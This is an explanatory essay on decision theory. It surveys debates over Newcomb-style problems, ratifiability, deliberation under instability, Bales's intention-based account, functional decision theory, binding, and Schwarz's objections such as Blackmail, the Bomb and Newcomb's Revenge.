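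One of Ahmed's bets makes the problem with independence especially clear. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version in which you are certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you won't raise your arm. If you raise it, you win $10 if P is true and lose $1 if P is false. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and lose $10 if P is false. Holding P fixed, raising your arm is better by $9. But raising it would show that P is false, so you would be sure to lose $1. Kment thinks you should keep it down, and proposes that we follow EDT to the extent that we believe facts beyond our influence determine what we do, and CDT otherwise.

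In the bet, you are certain that P is true exactly when your arm stays down. If you treated X\* as probabilistically independent of P, you would also have to treat it as independent of whether your arm goes up, so choosing X\* would be useless as a way of raising it. If you are certain of determinism, you therefore can't regard a choice as independent of the whole past and also expect it to move your body. You could still regard it as independent of one past fact, such as the prediction, but you would need a reason to single that fact out, and in Newcomb's problem you have evidence that the choice and the prediction are not independent.

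### A choice that undermines itself

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice stays the same however the agent's beliefs about the prediction change. It does not in an example from 2014 that Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, uses to ask what the options are. You may open a black box or a white box and keep what is inside. An almost perfect predictor has filled them according to which one she expected you to open:

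| | She predicted black | She predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 |

If you start undecided, with a credence of 0.5 in each prediction, white is worth $500,000.50 and black $501. But as you settle on white, you become confident that the predictor foresaw this and that the black box holds $1,000. If you then switch to black, you become confident that the million is in the white box.

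In the early 1980s, a popular remedy was to require that an option be ratifiable, meaning that it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. Here neither box is ratifiable. Brian Skyrms pointed out a worse problem, which Schwarz illustrates by adding a third option, opening neither box, which pays one cent. If the predictor foresaw that choice, she left both boxes empty. Opening neither box is then the only ratifiable option, since a cent is better than an empty box. But it is plainly a bad choice, because opening either box guarantees at least a dollar.

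Skyrms's alternative was to model deliberation as a gradual process. When you notice that white looks better, you become slightly more confident that you will open it. You then recalculate with your new credences, adjust them again, and continue until nothing changes. In the two-box example you stop when the boxes look equally good. If *b* is your credence that you will open the black box, and you trust the predictor completely, this happens when

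2*b* + 1,000(1 − *b*) = 1,000,000*b* + (1 − *b*).

The solution is *b* ≈ 0.001, where each box is worth about $999. You are almost sure you will open the white box, but you have not decided to.

Schwarz likes this picture but has doubts about the process. It is unclear why discovering that white has a higher expected utility should count as evidence that you will choose it. The end point can also depend on your initial beliefs about what you will do. For example, someone who begins very confident that they will open neither box ends up with a cent.

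### Can indecision be an option?

Schwarz argues that a rational agent in the two-box example should remain undecided. If the options are acts, CDT then gives no advice about which one to choose. If the options are decisions, it seems natural to include states of indecision too, in which the agent rules out some acts and leaves others open. One such option is a state that leads to the black box with probability 0.001 and to the white box otherwise. It is ratifiable because an agent in that state sees neither outright decision as better. When the agent may also open neither box, there are two ratifiable options, worth about $999 and one cent respectively, and the agent can take the better one. Schwarz finds this result attractive and treats it as a further argument that options are decisions.

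The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose first that she can detect your indecision but not how it will resolve, so she guesses "black" with probability 0.001 whatever you end up doing. Remaining undecided is then worth about $999, and so is deciding outright on either box, so you have no reason to leave the state of indecision.

Now suppose that she also foresees how the state will resolve, so she has put the small prize in whichever box you end up opening. The state is then worth about $1. But you still think it 99.9% likely that she predicted white, so you would expect about $999 from deciding on black outright. The state therefore no longer looks stable. No other mixture of the two looks stable either, because its value lies between $1 and $2 and one of the outright decisions always looks better.

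Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and is waiting for you in the predicted city. If dying is worth −10 and surviving 0, Skyrms would value perfect indecision at −5, the average of the two acts. But Schwarz notes that if Death foresees how your indecision will resolve, you are certain to die, so indecision is worth −10. Deciding on either city would still seem to give you an even chance of survival, which is worth −5. So no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable.

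The original post had already touched on the difficulty, ending with the question of what you should do if someone severely punishes indecision or if you dislike leaving things open. With a $1,000 fine for remaining undecided, the balanced state in the two-box example would be worth about −$1, while each outright decision would still look worth $999.

By 2021 Schwarz was unsure what to say about such problems. Perhaps every choice is irrational, perhaps decision theory has no answer, or perhaps we need a backup rule. Suppose Death predicts outright decisions correctly 60% of the time but always predicts correctly how indecision resolves. Picking a city outright seems reasonable, since it gives you a 40% chance of avoiding Death. But it is an unratifiable act, and Schwarz worries that the same reasoning might justify unratifiable acts even in problems that have a ratifiable option.

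J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He added indecision to Death in Damascus as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is waiting. Deliberation still has its equilibrium at a credence of one half in going to each city and zero in indecision. But being evenly split between the cities seems to be indecision, so the theory both requires and forbids it. Schwarz agreed that states of indecision are not further options, but maintained that they can still be the solution to a decision problem, as long as we count their particular drawbacks. He thereby gave up part of the 2014 proposal, and with it much of the support that unstable problems seemed to give to treating decisions as options.

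Whether indecision could have an option proposition depends on what indecision is. Schwarz distinguishes two views in *CDT for reflective agents*. On the first, indecision is a distinctive mental state, and a chancy process below the level of reasoning eventually selects the act. This state could be one of the agent's control states and have its own X\*, although an agent built without the chancy process would lack that option. On the second view, which Schwarz attributes to Frank Arntzenius, being undecided is just being unsure what you will do. Indecision is then not an additional option, but the view doesn't explain how the agent comes to act.

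### The psychopath and the android

The best-known unstable problem is Andy Egan's Psycho Button (2007). Pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, and you would welcome this unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you aren't a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think you shouldn't press it, while CDT seems to favour pressing.

Schwarz denies that CDT has this result for anyone who can reflect on her own deliberation. Suppose pressing is worth −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you are not, while doing nothing is worth 0. Deciding to press would convince you that you are a psychopath, and deciding not to would convince you that pressing is safe. Your deliberation balances at a 10% inclination to press, where pressing is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

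Ahmed objects that CDT is committed to pressing after all. He imagines a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but which non-psychopaths press too. Pressing it is better than doing nothing, and in a choice between the two buttons alone, CDT favours the free one. By transitivity, pressing the free button should then be better than doing nothing. *Push the Button* (online 2022) also appeals to the transitivity of preference, but in defence of CDT and against the common intuition. Schwarz replies to Ahmed that the value of pressing changes with the alternatives. When you must press one of the buttons, you expect to press the free one, conclude that you are a psychopath and value pressing it at −90. In Egan's case, pressing it is worth 0. The three comparisons rest on different beliefs, so they can't be combined to show that pressing the free button is better than doing nothing.

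Some other responses don't change the options. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may explain some of the intuition against pressing. Some people want a theory whose advice doesn't shift during deliberation, but Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of that kind satisfies Savage's Sure Thing Principle, roughly the rule that you should prefer A to B if you would prefer A however some open question turned out.

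*Intentions and instability* (Bales 2018, *Philosophical Studies*) is the most direct attempt to solve the problem through the nature of options. It replaces the psychopaths with murderous androids. Lil can press a button that deactivates all of them. She gives only a 1% credence to being an android herself, but she knows that humans rarely press such buttons and that androids have subconscious self-destructive tendencies. Ridding the world of androids is worth 5 and her own death −100, so under CDT pressing has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4, against 0 for refraining.

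Bales accepts that Lil should refrain, and argues that CDT allows this if her options are intentions. Following Michael Bratman and Richard Holton, he holds that an intention settles what you will do unless you reconsider and revise it. Whether you reconsider is a matter of habit, and Bales proposes that a rational person's habits depend on the stakes. If you resolve while sober not to drive home drunk, you should keep that resolution later, when only a minor inconvenience seems to be at stake. But you should reconsider if much more seems to be at stake than when you formed the intention.

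If Lil forms the intention to press, she becomes 99% confident that she is an android. Her life now seems to be at stake, so she reconsiders. Keeping the intention is worth about −94 and revising it is worth 0, so she switches to refraining. She formed this second intention when her life was at stake, and now only the fate of the androids is, so she doesn't reconsider again.

Bales considers three objections. The first is that forming an intention to press and then revising it looks wasteful. He replies that if Lil expects to change her mind, the intention is worth −1 (the effort of revising it), so CDT favours refraining from the start. The second is that another rule of thumb advises against reconsidering in response to changes you foresaw. Bales thinks the stakes can override this rule. For example, a small boy who vows never to date girls, knowing that his feelings will change, should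 still reconsider once they do. The third is that one might apply CDT to reconsidering itself. Bales answers that habits aren't decisions, but concedes that his defence fails for any version of CDT that evaluates habits.

This solution depends more on the habits than on the choice of options. Once Lil intends to refrain, she is again confident that she is human, and pressing is again worth 4. She refrains only because she doesn't reconsider. The main argument is also in tension with the reply about wasted effort. Forming the intention to press makes Lil think she is an android because it makes her think she will press. If she expects to revise the intention, she has no reason to think she will press. She then has no new reason to fear for her life, unless the bare intention is itself a sign of being an android. But she would have revised the intention because of that fear.

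## Policies as options: functional decision theory and binding

Bales's android case depends on habits that Lil had before she saw the button. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives more weight to what an agent was like before the choice arose. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure, supposing that the procedure gives this output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In the version they prefer, the output is a policy, a rule for what to do given each observation the agent might make.

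### What an FDT agent evaluates

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on one while the other still showed 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" on a common function. They think it also holds between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her, so when she imagines choosing differently, she should imagine a different prediction too.

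In the original Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent therefore gets the same figures as an EDT agent and takes one box. But if a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, she smokes, as a CDT agent would, because the lesion isn't a model of her reasoning and so she holds it fixed. How the predictor works matters for the same reason. The blog post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that if the predictor went only by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, an FDT agent should take both boxes.

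Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules like this:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

E is an expected value, V is the utility of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is her probability function, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator *do* sets a variable to a value and changes only the things that depend on it. A CDT agent varies her physical act, while an FDT agent varies the output of her procedure. A CDT agent also takes what she sees as given, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to pick out which output to vary, so she can suppose that she might have seen something else.

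This formula covers one output for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention whole policies only in two notes, where they say that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Two full boxes

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the two boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. She is right 99% of the time. If you see the million, then under both CDT and EDT you should take both boxes, because that is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the second is worth $1,000,000.

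An FDT agent asks instead what would happen if her procedure had a certain output for a full box. If the output is one-boxing, there is a 99% chance that the predictor filled the box and she gets the million. Otherwise she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Her expected payoff is 990,000 + 10 = $990,010. If the output is two-boxing, there is a 1% chance that the predictor filled the box by mistake and she gets $1,001,000. Otherwise she sees an empty box and gets $1,000. Her expected payoff is then 10,010 + 990 = $11,000. So when she sees a full box, she takes only that box and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see.

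Yudkowsky and Soares don't list the policies for this problem, but their assumptions give each one a value:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 |
| One box either way | $990,000 |
| Both boxes either way | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing in advance if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had committed to it. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, since without seeing the box she would one-box and probably get the million. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that one-boxers end up rich.

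They also compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure.

### Can a decision give you a policy?

Under Schwarz's Ability condition, a policy can be an option only if some decision available to you would result in your having that policy. The following application to policies is not Schwarz's.

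Suppose again that you see a full box. Whatever you decide, your decision procedure will have produced that output for that observation, so the single output passes the test. Schwarz grants something close to this in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we are already considering a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing.

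A whole policy is harder to make true by deciding, because it also covers what you would have done if the box had been empty, which deciding now doesn't change. If you were already disposed to take both boxes on seeing an empty one, then deciding to one-box does make "one box if full, both if empty" true, just as raising your hand makes it true that you raise your hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. But no decision would then give you a policy of one-boxing when the box is empty. So at most two of the four policies in the table meet the condition. If you don't know how you would have reacted to an empty box, those two fail Deliberational Certainty, because deciding wouldn't tell you which policy you have.

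In this problem, the part of the policy you can't choose is worth at most $990. The prediction matters far more, and the predictor based it on what you were like yesterday. Can a decision made today make it true that you were a one-boxer then? The sentence "if I one-boxed, I would have been a one-boxer all along" is true on a "backtracking" reading, which reasons from a supposed act to the earlier state that would have produced it. But Schwarz thinks we should probably exclude such readings when we define what an agent can do.

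A defender of FDT could answer that a function's output has no date, so it doesn't come after the prediction. But this answer uses "would" in a different sense from the Ability condition. To treat yesterday's policy as an option today, the defender would have to reject both CDT and Schwarz's account of "can".

### Binding yourself in advance

The problem is much simpler if you know about the game before the predictor makes her prediction. In his 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that you should then commit yourself to one-boxing if you can. He means a strong kind of commitment that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004. It turns your later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a new decision.

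Binding causes the prediction, so CDT favours it. It also satisfies Ability, since a decision you can make now would give you the policy. But by the time you reach the boxes, your beliefs and desires no longer affect what you do. You then can't take both boxes, in the sense of "can" from *Objects of Choice*, just as someone falling from a helicopter can't stay in the air. This fits Schwarz's view that a rational agent might end up one-boxing but can't rationally *decide* to.

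Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, which would help with several puzzles about infinity. Schwarz is partly sympathetic, and notes that binding would also help people who can't otherwise make credible threats or promises. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the need for binding as a defect. Binding takes foresight and can be expensive, whereas an FDT agent just does what she would have bound herself to do. But binding was valuable because it affected the prediction, and acting as if you had bound yourself has no such effect after the prediction has been made.

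### When the best plan starts with the wrong step

Schwarz found that, even without appeal to FDT, some forms of CDT imply that a plan can be rational to choose but not rational to carry out. *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a simple example, Middle Knowledge:

The left-hand door leads to a transparent box with $7 in it. The right-hand door leads to a black box and a white box, and you would have to take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which one you would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. You are confident that you will go left, and you have no idea which box you would take on the right, since some mechanism below the level of reasoning would break the tie.

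Under CDT, going left is the best plan, since it is worth $7. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and you give a credence of 0.5 to the $10 being in the black one, so going right and taking the black box is worth $5, and so is going right and taking the white one. But if you evaluate only the first step, going right is worth about $10, because you would then take whichever box the mechanism selected, and that is where the psychologist put the money.

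EDT doesn't produce this gap. Given that you go right and take the black box, the psychologist almost certainly put the $10 there, so each right-hand plan is worth about $10.

Schwarz suggests allowing a plan that says only "go right" and leaves the choice of box open. That plan is worth $10, more than going left. Allowing it seems to violate Maximality, because "go right and take the black box" entails "go right". We can avoid this by making the new plan "go right without settling which box to take", which neither of the detailed plans entails. A CDT agent who can choose between these plans should deliberately leave the choice of box open.

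### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz's 2018 post grew out of a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which the journal rejected. In one of his examples, Blackmail, you have a secret that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face a similar threat again. Under FDT you should refuse, because she would probably not have threatened someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the threat has already arrived and you can no longer choose to avoid it.

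One defender replied in the comments that an FDT agent does pay if the blackmailer is fallible enough. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. If her error rate is above 0.1%, paying is cheaper. If she demanded only $1, the threshold would fall to one in a million. Schwarz accepted the general point, but his objection needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough.

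He also thinks that agents can resist blackmail without FDT. Under CDT, a victim should refuse to pay if he is proud enough to prefer bringing the blackmailer down. The same defender objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. Adding pride does change the problem, since the original victim cares only about avoiding ruin.

In the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. Under FDT, you should still take the left-hand box.

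*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts this because people who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it. As a policy, taking the left-hand box is hard to fault. It carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while the alternative costs $100 for certain, so it is better unless dying is as bad as losing $10²⁶. The question is whether that calculation still matters once you can see the bomb. The post quotes a comparison between criticizing this choice and mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed. But unlike those passengers, you know about the danger when you choose.

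Some defenders of functional decision theory question whether you know that what you seem to observe is really happening. They argue that a predictor examines how you would respond to observations that may never occur, so a story in which "you" see a bomb or receive a threat may describe something that never happens. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

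A more modest version of the idea is easier to accept. If the predictor runs a detailed simulation of you, you might be the simulation, and your choice would then cause the prediction. Suppose you see two full boxes and care about how much money the real agent gets. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gains the real agent about a million dollars, and if you are not, it costs $1,000. Even under CDT, you should then one-box if your credence that you are the simulation is above about 0.1%. But this argument works only for predictors who use such simulations, and it doesn't require policies to be options.

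### What should the agent suppose?

Schwarz also makes the more technical objection that a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if FDT outputs one-boxing, the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood to evaluate two-boxing. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. It is also unclear whether the agent should hold fixed what FDT outputs in other problems.

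Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. For now, they assume that someone has given the agent a correct graph of what depends on what. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison is fair for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but less helpful for one who is almost certain that her procedure outputs one-boxing, as Yudkowsky and Soares think an intelligent FDT agent would be.

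FDT can also rate an act by scenarios in which nobody performs it. In Blackmail, FDT favors refusing to pay because an agent who would refuse probably never receives a threat, and so never refuses anything. Schwarz points out that this can't be what would happen if you refused, since if you refused, you would refuse. Treating the policy as the option solves this problem, because someone who is never threatened can still have the policy of refusing if threatened. But this brings back the question of whether a decision made after the threat can give you that policy in time.

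Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem. This could be true, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the similar idea that the agent should suppose she uses a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so she would still have to suppose that this function behaved differently. Their objection isn't convincing if the predictor studied the agent herself, because if she had been different, the predictor would have studied someone different.

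Their objection is stronger when the other party is a twin who reasons the same way as the agent but whom the agent doesn't influence. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, an FDT agent cooperates with such a twin. Schwarz's replacement would not give this result, because supposing that *you* are a cooperative kind of agent implies nothing about the twin.

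It would also avoid a result that he finds especially strange. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT you should have children. One commenter objected that your father can't have faced the same choice, because the story gives him no similar reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had said only that you have reason to *believe* he did. If you suppose only that you are the kind of agent who remains childless, your father's choice doesn't change.

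### Newcomb's Revenge

Binding might be useful enough that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Wolfgang Spohn has endorsed this suggestion. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. It again has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but this time a demon has tried to work out what you would do in the *original* problem. She left the opaque box empty if she concluded that you would one-box there, and put $1 million in it if she concluded that you would two-box.

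Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who have bound themselves to one-box in the original problem. If the demon is right about them, they get $1,000, while people disposed to two-box in the original get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors in both problems, being a one-boxer gains you $999,000 in the original and costs you $1,000,000 in the revenge. Becoming a one-boxer in advance therefore pays only if you are at least slightly more likely to face the original than the revenge.

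Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem she faces. The revenge demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the revenge case and the original, since both predictors reward people for having a certain disposition. One difference is that in the original the agent can at least show the rewarded disposition in the choice she faces. But it would take an argument to show that this is what makes a problem fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. A CDT agent could equally call the original unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box.

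One commenter instead defended one-boxing on practical grounds. People constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us, which resembles the original Newcomb problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a better argument than the appeal to fairness, but it makes the case for FDT depend on what the world is like. Schwarz doubts that everyday cases of trust are Newcomb problems. People care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so keeping a promise may be their best option even under CDT.
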